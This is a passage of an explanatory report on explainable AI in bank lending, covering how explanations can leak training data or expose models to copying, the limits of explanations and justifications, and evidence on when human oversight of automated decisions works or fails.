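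Even with an 85 per cent success rate, most of the people an attacker flags may not have been in the training data. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the data, and is right about 85 per cent of each group. The attacker correctly flags 85 people and wrongly flags 1,485, so only about one in eighteen of those flagged was in the data. But an attack with a poor average success rate may still identify a few people almost with certainty. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) therefore want researchers to report what share of the people in the training data an attack finds when it wrongly flags at most 1 per cent of everyone else. In one test they cite, which used credit data, an attack using counterfactuals found 5.13 per cent at that level, compared with 1 per cent for random guessing.

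Some methods explain a decision by showing past cases, so they reveal records directly instead of leaving them to be guessed. A bank might show an applicant the record of an earlier borrower who defaulted. Shokri and colleagues tested a method that displays the training records with the most influence on a result. When they submitted patients' records from a hospital model's training data and asked for five examples, 63 per cent of the records appeared among their own examples. For children under ten, who made up 0.2 per cent of the patients, the figure was 100 per cent. Minorities were often more exposed than other people, but in a census dataset the records of Black people appeared slightly less often than average. Removing names would not fully solve the problem, because an unusual combination of details can identify someone.

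### Reconstructing the applicant's own data

An explanation can also expose the applicant herself if someone else gets hold of it. Suppose a bank's model subtracts 2 points for every 100 euros of monthly loan repayments, and its reference applicant repays 300 euros. In a model that simply adds up its inputs, the Shapley share of an input is

φ = w × (x − r)

where w is the weight, x the applicant's value and r the reference value. Anyone who knows w and r can turn this around to get x = r + φ/w. If the letter gives repayments a share of −10 points, she repays 800 euros a month, even if the letter never mentions that amount.

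Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof that exact Shapley values allow perfect reconstruction for linear models. They also describe an experiment in which researchers submitted their own data to Google, Microsoft and IBM services, learned how inputs related to explanations, and then estimated other people's inputs from their explanations. In another study, explanations helped reveal people's race or sex even when the model did not use that information, because other inputs were correlated with race or sex.

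The risk to a loan applicant depends mainly on who can see her letter. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data, which means restricting access, encrypting them, recording who opens them and deleting them after a set time. An organisation may overlook these ordinary security measures if it regards an explanation as harmless correspondence.

### The cost of adding noise

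Organisations can make explanations less revealing by making them less exact. Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (*DeepLeak*, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers. They adjusted the methods' settings or, where there were none to adjust, cut off extreme values, deleted small ones and added random noise. This reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3 per cent. But they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changed when they slightly altered the input, so an explanation that was the same for everybody would get a perfect score. They did not test whether people could still use the explanations.

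In the credit example, the applicant's Shapley shares were −25 for arrears and −15 for low income. If the bank adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points to each share, about one letter in four will wrongly present low income as the bigger problem. The bank would then struggle to claim that it had described the procedure it "actually applied". If it adds fresh noise each time someone asks, an attacker can request many explanations and average them to remove most of the noise.

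Differential privacy usually adds the noise during training instead. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the result:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the stronger the protection. In the comparison by Ben Hmida and colleagues, this kind of training reduced the models' performance by 2.5 to 10 per cent, with ε between 8 and 10. The formal guarantee is weak at ε = 8, because a result can be almost 3,000 times as likely with a person's record as without it. Even so, measured leakage fell sharply for most methods.

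An explanation calculated only from a differentially private model cannot break the model's privacy guarantee, but Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanations Leak* that releasing counterfactuals can substantially weaken the protection in practice. The guarantee only sets an upper limit on how much can leak, and an explanation may help an attacker get closer to that limit. The researchers also found that training a model privately does not necessarily make its explanations worse. However, private training does not protect an applicant whose letter someone steals, because the guarantee covers the training records and hers may not be one of them.

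A simpler option for a bank is to check people's identity and explain only real decisions to the person concerned. An attacker then cannot submit other people's data at will, and the applicant still gets an exact explanation. An online service that explains any record a user enters would need stronger protection.

### Giving reasons without giving away the model

When a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan without the recent arrears, it discloses how its model treats two versions of one application. The model covers every possible application, so a competitor could do little with one such explanation but might learn a great deal from a large collection.

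Suppose a bank's decision depends only on monthly income and total debt, and the boundary between approval and refusal is a straight line. It tells one applicant, who owes 10,000 euros, that she would have needed an income of 2,400 euros. It tells another, who owes 16,000 euros, that he would have needed 3,000. Anyone with both letters can work out the complete rule:

minimum income = 1,400 + debt / 10

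A competitor needs more letters if the model has more inputs or a curved boundary. Each exact counterfactual still reveals a point on or near that boundary, whereas a plain refusal shows only which side the applicant is on.

Experiments confirm that explanations make models easier to copy. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues cite, researchers needed 10 queries to copy a model that recognises handwritten digits with 95 per cent accuracy when each answer included gradients, and 1,000 when it included only the label. In another, a copy built from 1,000 queries with counterfactuals agreed with the original on about 93 per cent of cases. Other researchers used counterfactuals to recover decision trees exactly.

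Copying a model mainly harms the company that paid for it, since a competitor could benefit from its work at a fraction of the cost. Customers may suffer too, because someone with a good copy can use it to prepare attacks on their privacy without sending the bank any further suspicious queries. Copying is unlikely if a competitor has to collect letters from individual applicants. It is much easier if the bank offers an interactive form that lets people change the inputs and see the result, although such a form would also be one of the best explanations an applicant could get.

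Limiting queries helps, but less than it used to, because an attacker who learns more from each answer needs fewer queries and can spread them over several accounts. Adding noise is not reliable either. In one study in the review, altering the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Offering several different counterfactuals, as Wachter and her colleagues recommend, gives applicants more choice but also helps anyone trying to copy the model. A bank could resolve this conflict by giving each applicant several counterfactuals for her own case but limiting how many cases one person can submit.

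A full explanation of a scorecard reveals the model itself, so no such compromise is possible. A company that wants to keep its scorecard secret can still give reasons for individual decisions. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it has had to let an authority or court decide what else it may withhold.

### Real improvement and gaming

Cervera Navas gives no example of how people might exploit a model, and he does not distinguish exploitation from the changes that explanations are supposed to encourage. An applicant who pays off a debt after reading her letter has more money left each month and is more likely to repay a new loan, so she deserves her higher score. But the model might also favour people who apply in the morning, because morning applicants repaid more often in the past. If she learns this and applies in the morning instead of at midnight, her score rises although her finances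 are the same.

The same change in the data can reflect a real improvement or a trick. If someone pays off a bank loan with money borrowed privately from her brother, the debt disappears from her credit record, but she owes as much as before.

The lender loses money if it approves people who have only learned what to change in their applications. Honest applicants who never hear about the trick can also lose out, because they keep being refused for applying at midnight. Gaming is more likely when the change is easy, such as applying at a different time of day, than when it requires faking five years of payments reported by other banks.

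This supports a strong argument against secrecy. If people can raise their scores without becoming better borrowers, the criterion does not measure what the bank cares about. Keeping it secret hides this weakness and prevents applicants from contesting the criterion. The secret may not last either, since a broker who handles hundreds of applications can notice the pattern and sell the advice. The bank would do better to drop the time of day or rely on information that remains useful when everyone knows the bank uses it.

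A lender could object that a weak proxy may predict repayment well as long as applicants don't change their behaviour in response to it. Dropping the proxy could then make the model less accurate, and some reliable borrowers would be refused. This is a real drawback, but the lender can measure it and defend its choice before an authority, and it does not justify hiding the criterion from the people it affects.

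In fraud detection, even a well-chosen criterion may stop working once people know it. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training module on AI and data protection law, gives the example of a university that uses an algorithm to detect cheating in exams. A student who knows how the algorithm works might find a way to cheat without triggering it. Public authorities often give this reason for keeping parts of their fraud-risk systems secret.

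Secrecy is easiest to justify when people are hiding something and can easily avoid the warning sign, and when no publicly known test would work as well. Even then, it only needs to cover the signs and thresholds that investigators use to select cases. Someone about to lose a benefit should still hear the evidence against her. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why an independent body must be able to examine the secret criteria, because a fraud-risk system can also conceal discrimination.

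### Different details for different people

Wiewiórowski proposes giving the authorities more information than the public. The same approach can be used to decide how much to tell each group that needs an explanation. The table applies it to the bank.

| Recipient | What the bank provides | What it can withhold | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The exact reasons for her own result and what would have changed it | Other people's records and, where an authority or court allows it, the full formula | An identity check and secure delivery |
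| Operator | The same reasons, the case file, and the model's known errors and missing information | Training records and source code | Access only to assigned cases, with a log |
| Auditor | Test access for many queries, results for different groups, and documentation | Names and other details the audit does not require | A duty of confidentiality and a secure place to work |
| Authority | Whatever it lawfully requests, including training data and, in certain cases, source code | Nothing within the scope of a lawful request | Professional secrecy |

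A leak from the authority could do the most harm, but the law already provides some protection. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, the GDPR binds the staff of data protection authorities to secrecy even after they leave, and the AI Act also requires authorities to protect trade secrets. An auditor hired by the bank may have no such duty by law, so the bank has to write one into the contract.

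Giving people different amounts of detail works only if all the versions are true. An applicant cannot compare her short letter with the material the authority sees, so someone with fuller access has to check a sample of letters against the model. The bank also has to keep its documentation up to date, or the authority may order safeguards for a system the bank no longer uses.

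## Judgements that an explanation leaves to people

Suppose a credit agency confused the applicant with another woman of the same name and put that woman's missed payments in her file. The bank's model gave the applicant 10 points, and the bank wrote to her that it would have approved her loan without the recent arrears. That explanation is short and clear, and it is faithful to the model, since removing the arrears raises her score to 40, above the pass mark of 35. But she has never missed a payment, so by the bank's own rules she should have received the loan.

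HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, lists incorrect input data as one source of wrong automated results. Explanation methods do not correct such data, because they only describe what a model did with the data it received. Cervera Navas concluded in his 2023 post for the EDPS that explainable AI needs human intelligence. The namesake case supports him to the extent that someone or something has to detect the mistake, but a program that compared dates of birth might have detected it sooner than a person.

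### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation can identify what produced the refusal without justifying it, that is, without showing that it was right. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, gives the example of a chess player who chooses a move because it makes the board look more balanced. This reason explains the move but does not justify it. The move may still be the best one available, for reasons he never considered, but his preference for balance is a poor guide to choosing the next one.

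The decision to refuse the applicant has an explanation but no justification. By contrast, if a model refuses a man because of his postcode, and he is already unable to pay his debts, the refusal may be justified, but not by his postcode.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that justification matters more than explanation. They imagine a fully transparent formula for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Nobody would trust the formula, because everyone can understand it. Conversely, they cite paracetamol, as London cited aspirin, as a treatment that people trust without fully understanding it. They conclude that a reliable and justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* takes a related position and recommends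 evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes.

The paracetamol example is not quite comparable to a loan decision. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) replies to London that a treatment is not a decision. A doctor may not know how a drug works, but she can say why she prescribed it to this patient, and a colleague can check her reasons.

The namesake case also shows why a justification cannot replace an explanation. Suppose the bank had told the applicant only that people with low incomes default more often. This may be true and a good reason for caution, but it did not decide her case, because the bank approves people with low incomes who have no arrears. She would have checked her income, found it correct and given up. She found the mistake only because the bank told her which input had changed the outcome.

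Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, describes a neuroradiologist who supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by citing protein deposits in a brain scan, her training on thousands of scans and the high accuracy of her earlier classifications. Peters considers these strong reasons to accept her conclusion and suggests that an opaque model with an XAI system could, in principle, provide similar ones. For the bank's model, they would be the arrears, its training data and its record of accurate predictions. The refusal would still be wrong because the model was given the wrong person's file. General reasons to rely on a source do not reveal an error of this kind.

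### Is the record true?

An applicant can tell whether the missed payments on her record are hers, which a model cannot determine from the payment data alone. Robbins (2019) nevertheless thinks that explanations should mainly go to the person who uses the algorithm. He argues that an applicant who is told her debts are high for her income cannot judge whether they are high enough to justify a refusal. This is a fair point about lending standards, but the applicant needs no expertise to know whether the arrears are hers, and an experienced caseworker has no special insight into whose they are. Robbins accepts that she may need an explanation to contest an incorrect decision, though he treats this as a separate goal from keeping control of the algorithm.

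A machine could still be better at finding such mistakes overall. Suppose 100 applications to a bank contain somebody else's arrears. A program that compares names, addresses and dates of birth might find 90 of them before the bank decides. If the bank instead relied on applicants to object to wrong refusals, and only one in five read the letter carefully and did so, it would find 20.

The bank would have to choose the right kind of program. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that a judge needs a system that retrieves specific, well-documented cases rather than one that invents them. For the same reason, the bank should retrieve the original entry for each missed payment instead of asking a language model to summarise the applicant's credit history.

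Record-matching programs mostly compare records with other records. If the credit agency has already copied the applicant's date of birth into her namesake's file, the dates in the two records will match even though the records belong to different people. The applicant might then have to send in her bank statements, but software could read those too. The bank therefore does not need an employee to check whether an input is true, as long as the applicant can submit evidence that the bank does not have.

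The evidence may also be inconclusive. If the dates of birth differ by one digit, the records may belong to two people, or one may contain a typing error. The bank can refuse the loan until the applicant proves the arrears are not hers, or ignore the arrears until the agency confirms that they are. Software can apply either policy, but the choice determines whether the applicant risks being wrongly refused or the bank risks lending to someone with arrears.

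### Is the reason permissible and good?

Suppose another applicant really did miss two payments, because he was in hospital. The bank's data may show that people with missed payments default more often, but that does not settle whether the bank should count payments missed through illness, or whether it should subtract an extra 10 points because he is also poor.

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this kind of doubt normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do. Her example is a self-driving car that must hit either one person or five. Good sensors might predict the injuries almost exactly, but the car's designers could still be unsure what it should do. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a similar point about politics in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025). He finds the lasting role of people in judgements where values conflict, and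 gives immigration policy as an example of a question with no single right answer.

Much of this work, however, is applying rules that people have already made. The law forbids certain grounds for refusal, and software can change the postcode in thousands of applications to test whether it has a forbidden effect on the decision. A language model could also generate, in plain language, an objection that a busy caseworker had missed. Babic and colleagues cite several research projects on producing justifications for AI decisions, but they leave open whether anyone should automate this.

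Such systems would need checking themselves. In Young's 2026 experiments, the share of explanations that counted as faithful depended considerably on which language models judged them. A bank that uses one model to audit another has to test the auditor on cases where the bank already knows the answer. It can build a model with a hidden postcode effect and check whether the auditor finds it, but it can't run a similar test on whether penalising illness is fair, because people disagree about the right answer.

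In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), Robbins gives this as one reason not to let machines make evaluations at all. He adds that machines lack the moral agency to evaluate and should not be in a position to change people's values. He had earlier proposed limiting machines to descriptions, in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020). A camera system could report that a man is "solitary" and "loitering", but a person would have to decide whether he is suspicious. Similarly, the bank's software could report two missed payments but not call the applicant unreliable.

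This division is useful but hard to maintain, because whoever chooses the descriptions influences the evaluation. "Loitering", unlike "waiting", already suggests that the man has no good reason to be there.

Cox raises a difficulty with simply choosing a rule and programming it. Suppose the bank's directors think that penalising arrears caused by illness is probably fair, but that it does serious harm if they are wrong. Dropping the penalty would cost the bank very little. Programming the view they think more likely would ignore how serious the harm would be if that view is mistaken. Developers could give several moral views different weights in the program, but somebody would still have to choose the weights.

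The directors may not choose wisely either. The case for leaving the decision to people is that those who live under a rule should have some say in it, through legislators, regulators and their own complaints. A machine might suggest a better rule, but the rule would have no authority over them unless they accepted it.

### Does the system cover this case?

Robbins (2019) describes software that classifies moles as malignant or harmless but performs poorly on dark skin. Skin colour is not among the reasons for the software's classifications, so an explanation of a patient's result would not reveal the problem. A doctor has to know which patients the developers tested the software on, which is another use for the documentation that Asghari and colleagues recommend.

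Machines could take over some of this too. A program can compare each new patient or applicant with the training data and withhold its result if there are too few similar cases. It can also report a range of plausible scores instead of a single one. If an applicant's range is 30 to 42, which includes the pass mark of 35, the program can send the file to a caseworker. Schneier imagines a similar arrangement, in which people work out the rules and machines apply them and hand back the hard cases. He offers it as a possibility and cites no system that does it reliably.

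An uncertainty warning indicates that the data are unusual, but the data may not include what makes a case exceptional. Such a warning would not have helped the woman with the namesake. Her file shows a low income and recent arrears, like many others the bank has seen, so the program might give her a range of 6 to 14 and refuse her with high confidence. The man who was in hospital would not stand out either, because the model has no field for hospital stays.

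Developers could add a field for illness, and a language model could read the letter sent with an application. These additions would catch more exceptions, but somebody will eventually miss payments for a reason nobody anticipated. A caseworker could recognise that reason if she saw the file, but in Schneier's arrangement the machine selects which files she sees. Applicants therefore need a way to ask for a review even when the system rates its decision as certain.

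A system can also be used outside its purpose when its data look normal. If a landlord buys the bank's credit scores to choose tenants, the applicants may look exactly like the bank's loan applicants. A program could detect that the documentation mentions only loans, but whether people should be refused a home because of a credit score is again a question about which reasons are permissible.

### Who answers for the refusal?

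Robbins (2020) argues that people cannot delegate moral accountability to machines. In the European Data Protection Supervisor's case, the credit agency, the model's developer and several people at the bank all contributed to the refusal. According to an article on AIhub, a website about AI research, finding fault usually means identifying an actor, establishing a duty and connecting a breach of that duty to an injury. This approach assumes human agents and a visible chain of causes. According to the article, both assumptions fail for agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, such as deleting databases or advising patients.

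Courts routinely hold companies to account even though companies are not human beings. Legislators could perhaps make AI systems accountable in the same way, by giving them legal standing and requiring them to carry insurance. An AI system could also keep a complete record of its work and answer an applicant's questions at any hour, which most banks do not offer.

These arrangements would help the applicant get information and compensation. But accountability also means that whoever is accountable may face consequences, and someone other than the software would pay for the insurance. If the bank pays, it is simpler to hold the bank responsible directly, as data protection law already does. If someone else pays, the bank could choose a model carelessly and leave others to pay for the damage. Making the model more accurate would reduce the harm but would not settle who should be responsible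 for the harm that remains.

A bank can be accountable for a refusal that no employee saw, so this argument does not require a person to decide every application. The bank should not be able to avoid responsibility by blaming a caseworker who had neither the time nor the authority to change the result. It needs to name someone who can correct the applicant's record, reverse the refusal and change the process that caused it.

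### Should the bank have delegated the decision at all?

Robbins went further in 2019, arguing that the demand for explanations applies to decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. If his daughter hits her brother, he expects a reason, but if she suddenly starts dancing, "I don't know" is good enough. Similarly, he sees no need to explain the output of software that listens for signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. He reports that the software was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. The operator still decides what to do, although Robbins acknowledges a colleague's worry that operators might assume there is no cardiac arrest when the software gives no alert.

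Refusing a loan does require an explanation, so he thinks a bank should not leave that decision to opaque machine learning. He supports this with what he calls a catch-22. An explanation is useful only if someone can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable. But if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

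Buijsman rejects the last step. People can often recognise good reasons without being able to write down a complete set of rules. They can tell whether someone drives well, or whether a program identified a cat using the right part of a picture, without being able to fully define good driving or what a cat looks like. For loans, a list of acceptable considerations would also leave out the weights. A bank may know that it can consider income and arrears, but not how many points to subtract for each. Machine learning can find those numbers and, as Rudin's work shows, can sometimes put them in a scorecard that everyone can read.

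Robbins argued instead in 2025 that the need for an explanation depends on whether people can check the output independently. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can order a biopsy, so Robbins sees no ethical need for an explanation. There is no such check on whether a bank or employer chose the best applicant, so people have to assess the considerations behind the choice. He thinks post-hoc explanations are too unreliable for that, since they add one opaque process to another, and he recommends avoiding black boxes wherever interpretability is required.

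The biopsy example offers limited reassurance because a doctor will probably order a biopsy if the program raises an alarm, but not if it wrongly classifies a cancer as harmless. A result that is easy to verify in principle can therefore go unverified when an error is most dangerous.

His objection to post-hoc explanations is also too broad. In 2023, Buijsman considered a similar worry, that each explanation tool would need another tool to check it. He replied that some tools, including counterfactual explanations, correctly describe part of a model's behaviour without making the whole model transparent. Babic and Cohen make a related criticism in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, arguing that current methods often cannot guide people's actions. But the bank's statement about the applicant's arrears comes from running her application again without them, and she can act on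 it by proving that the arrears are not hers.

Caseworkers also benefit from explanations. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* bases its main argument on the needs of people who make decisions as well as those who receive them. A caseworker who discovers that the arrears belong to a namesake, and knows only that the model is usually right, cannot tell whether the mistake affected the score. She needs to know how much the arrears contributed, or to be able to run the model again without them.

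Robbins is more convincing on the premise of his catch-22, that people must be able to judge the considerations in an explanation. If nobody at the bank can say whether a penalty for illness would be acceptable, an explanation that mentions one will not help. But his remedy would not have protected the applicant from her namesake's arrears, because a simple program with rules that everyone had approved would also have refused her.

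### Which judgements could machines take over?

Cox describes a dispute between people who defend a right to a human decision and people who think the right is only to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. She doubts that explanations favour humans as much as the first group believes. For example, a judge torn between two readings of a law may choose the result that would do less harm if she is wrong, then write an opinion that defends only one reading. The opinion would not fully describe how the judge reached her decision, even though she acted in good faith. Cox also criticises the second group for assuming that people know what "better" means.

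People largely know how to judge a method of checking records. A better one finds more of the wrong records and discards fewer of the correct ones. It is harder to measure how well a program recognises cases outside its range, but a bank can collect past exceptions and count how many the program would have caught. People are needed for these two tasks because of present technical limits. If a machine does them better, requiring an employee to do them would leave more applicants with other people's arrears on their records.

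Judging whether a reason is permissible is only partly a technical task. Machines may become very good at finding forbidden reasons, but deciding which reasons to forbid is a question of legitimacy. The bank also remains responsible for the outcome, however accurate its software becomes. The claim that XAI needs human intelligence therefore combines different needs. People may be needed less to find forbidden reasons as systems improve, but they will still be needed to decide which reasons to forbid and to answer for outcomes.

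The bank can test how far the technical need has diminished. It could plant 50 namesake errors in 1,000 files, give the same files to its caseworkers and to a program, and hand the checking over to the program if it finds clearly more of the errors than the caseworkers do without discarding more genuine arrears. It could not use the same test to hand over the decision about how to treat illness, because there is no set of correct answers that everyone affected would accept.

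## When human supervision works and when it fails

A bank that uses caseworkers to make judgements its model cannot make still has to find out whether the caseworkers judge well. TechDispatch 2/2025 covers the conditions that human supervision needs. The EDPS published it on 23 September 2025, following a workshop with Karlstad University in 2024.

### What the EDPS counts as oversight

For the EDPS, oversight is "meaningful" if a person's involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality. It is "effective" if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The two definitions overlap, and both depend on results. To show that its oversight is meaningful, a bank therefore needs evidence that the caseworker improves decisions, not just a job description and a signature.

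The EDPS also wants organisations to treat a decision-support system as automated if operators rely heavily on its recommendations. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the rating.

Most of the TechDispatch is a critique of twelve assumptions, which the EDPS sorts into three groups. Two of the assumptions concern the technology: that a system will operate under the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. But a system may detect that it is uncertain and still carry on because nobody built a way for it to hand the case over.

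Seven assumptions concern the interaction between people and systems:

- Automation does not influence human judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
- Operators have the authority to decide.
- People and machines work better together.
- Operators have adequate means to override the system.
- Explainable AI improves oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a system's defects.

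The UK exams regulator, Ofqual, is an example of supervision without authority. In 2020 its algorithm gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The last three assumptions are that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions. In 2018, the safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show on her phone when the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US investigators found that she was too distracted to react in time, but also that Uber's design had done too little to keep her attentive.

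The EDPS chose most of its examples because something went wrong. They show that each assumption can fail, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### Bainbridge's irony

Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why a capable and willing operator may still fail. A company installs an automatic control system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working well. If the computer processes more variables than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor had "been given an impossible task".

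She noticed another irony in how designers divide the work. They automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever remains, an arbitrary collection of tasks that are often the hardest.

A bank caseworker may have to approve scores that a model calculated from several hundred inputs. She cannot repeat the calculation, and the bank bought the model because it expected better predictions than hers. If she only asks herself whether a score looks right, she will tend to accept plausible mistakes and question results that are odd but correct.

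The irony is weaker if the caseworker has information that the model lacks, such as a letter from a hospital or evidence that the arrears belong to a namesake. She then doesn't need to be better than the model at predicting repayment. HIIG likewise concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. So the bank should ask her to check things the model cannot check, rather than to give a second opinion on the score.

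A system's reliability can also make it harder to supervise. If a model makes one mistake in 100 files and a caseworker reviews 40 a day, she will see about two mistakes in a five-day week. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that people who work with a reliable system rationally turn their attention to other tasks, and can become careless if nothing bad happens for some time. A study by Dell'Acqua, cited in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), found signs of this in recruiting. Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI system, but with a better one they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

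### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting findings in breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

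| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system suggested the wrong category, the least experienced radiologists rated only two or three of the 12 images correctly on average. The most experienced rated five or six correctly, so even they got more than half wrong on average. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow the system when it wrongly suggested a higher category.

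According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. The experiment therefore cannot show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. The gap between the two columns is very large, but harder images could account for some of it.

Another study suggests that people check less carefully when a system reassures them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. They also looked at these images less closely, so they may have missed the cancers altogether rather than noticed them and deferred to the AI. A caseworker who sees a reassuring score before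 she opens a file could likewise read it less carefully.

### Recruiters and lenders who went their own way

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, found almost the opposite problem. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 people in Germany and Italy as "applicants". Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, a stand-in for performance at work. They also each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender.

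The researchers used the results to train models that predicted which applicants would do well. The "generic" models included gender and nationality as inputs, while the "fair" models left them out. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. 460 decided alone, 474 received recommendations from a fair model, and 477 received them from a generic model. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

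Participants who had a model saw its grade for each characteristic, based on LIME, so they could tell, for example, that being a woman had lowered an applicant's grade. The researchers also told them which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They earned no more than the professionals who had no AI, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either model.

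But the models still influenced whom the professionals chose. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair model, this preference disappeared. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and also against Italians. They ignored the models too often to benefit from their predictions, but followed the generic one often enough to adopt its bias. Explanations and an explicit warning did not prevent this, although the experiment had no group without explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped at all.

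The study that the EDPS describes as "field experiments" took place online, with small payments and applicants who did sums rather than a real job. However, its participants were working professionals, and 13 of them later discussed their decisions in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not seem willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when to override an AI recommendation and whether their past decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) accordingly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

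Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour they observed as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a system's advice, rather than automation bias. Training people simply to be more sceptical might have helped the radiologists but made the recruiters and lenders even worse at using good advice. A bank therefore has to find out whether its own caseworkers tend to trust the system too much or too little.

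### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions. The EDPS adopted these conditions in 2025 in plainer words. The table gives both versions, with the original terms in brackets.

| Condition | In the credit office | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene (causal power) | The caseworker can reverse a refusal before the letter goes out | Managers routinely cancel her changes |
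| Access to relevant information (epistemic access) | She has the case file and knows what the model leaves out | She sees only the score |
| Agency (self-control) | She is alert and free to act on her judgement | Exhaustion, or fear of the consequences |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent wrong refusals | A bonus for closing files quickly |

The two versions differ on the third condition. Sterz and colleagues require that the operator can choose any available action and carry it out, so someone too bored to pay attention does not meet the condition. The EDPS means the ability to override a decision when appropriate. This partly repeats the first condition, but the EDPS is also concerned about operators who have an override button and are afraid to press it.

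Sterz and colleagues match 16 factors that help or hinder oversight to the four conditions. They match the understandability of a system, which includes XAI, only to the second condition, epistemic access, whereas training can help with all four. The classification is conceptual, and parts of it still need empirical testing. An explanation of the model's output might also give a caseworker the confidence to contradict a score, because she could point to a specific reason. But she could not override the score if her manager had forbidden it, and she might not want to if her bonus depended on speed.

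XAI alone is not enough to meet even the second condition, because the caseworker also has to understand the application itself and know what to do when she finds a mistake.

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, a caseworker who had no time to read a file, or no power to change the result, is not responsible for a wrong refusal even if she signed it. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's term for such people, "moral crumple zones", because an operator who takes the blame protects the system as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. The EDPS therefore wants organisations to look for the causes of a failure in the design, procedures and working conditions.

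### Job seekers in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories. It relied on data such as their age, education and work history, and the category determined how much support they received. Client advisers supervised the system and had the authority to change a person's category.

According to the EDPS, staff had the authority to override the algorithm but could rarely use it properly. They had too many cases, too little training, and no clear guidelines on when or how to override it. The way the system presented its results made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person in front of them. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

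Several conditions failed at once. The advisers lacked information, and their workload made it harder to act on what they did know. Where managers prohibited overrides, the advisers could not intervene in practice, regardless of the rules. Better explanations could have helped an adviser recognise that a category was wrong, but in those offices she would still have had to leave it unchanged.

### Robodebt in Australia

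Robodebt was an automated system that the Australian government used between 2016 and 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared income data from the tax office with the income people had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency. A difference between the figures often led to a debt notice. But a difference does not prove that someone owes money, since the two records may cover different periods or one may contain a mistake. A person therefore needed to investigate the difference before the government demanded repayment.

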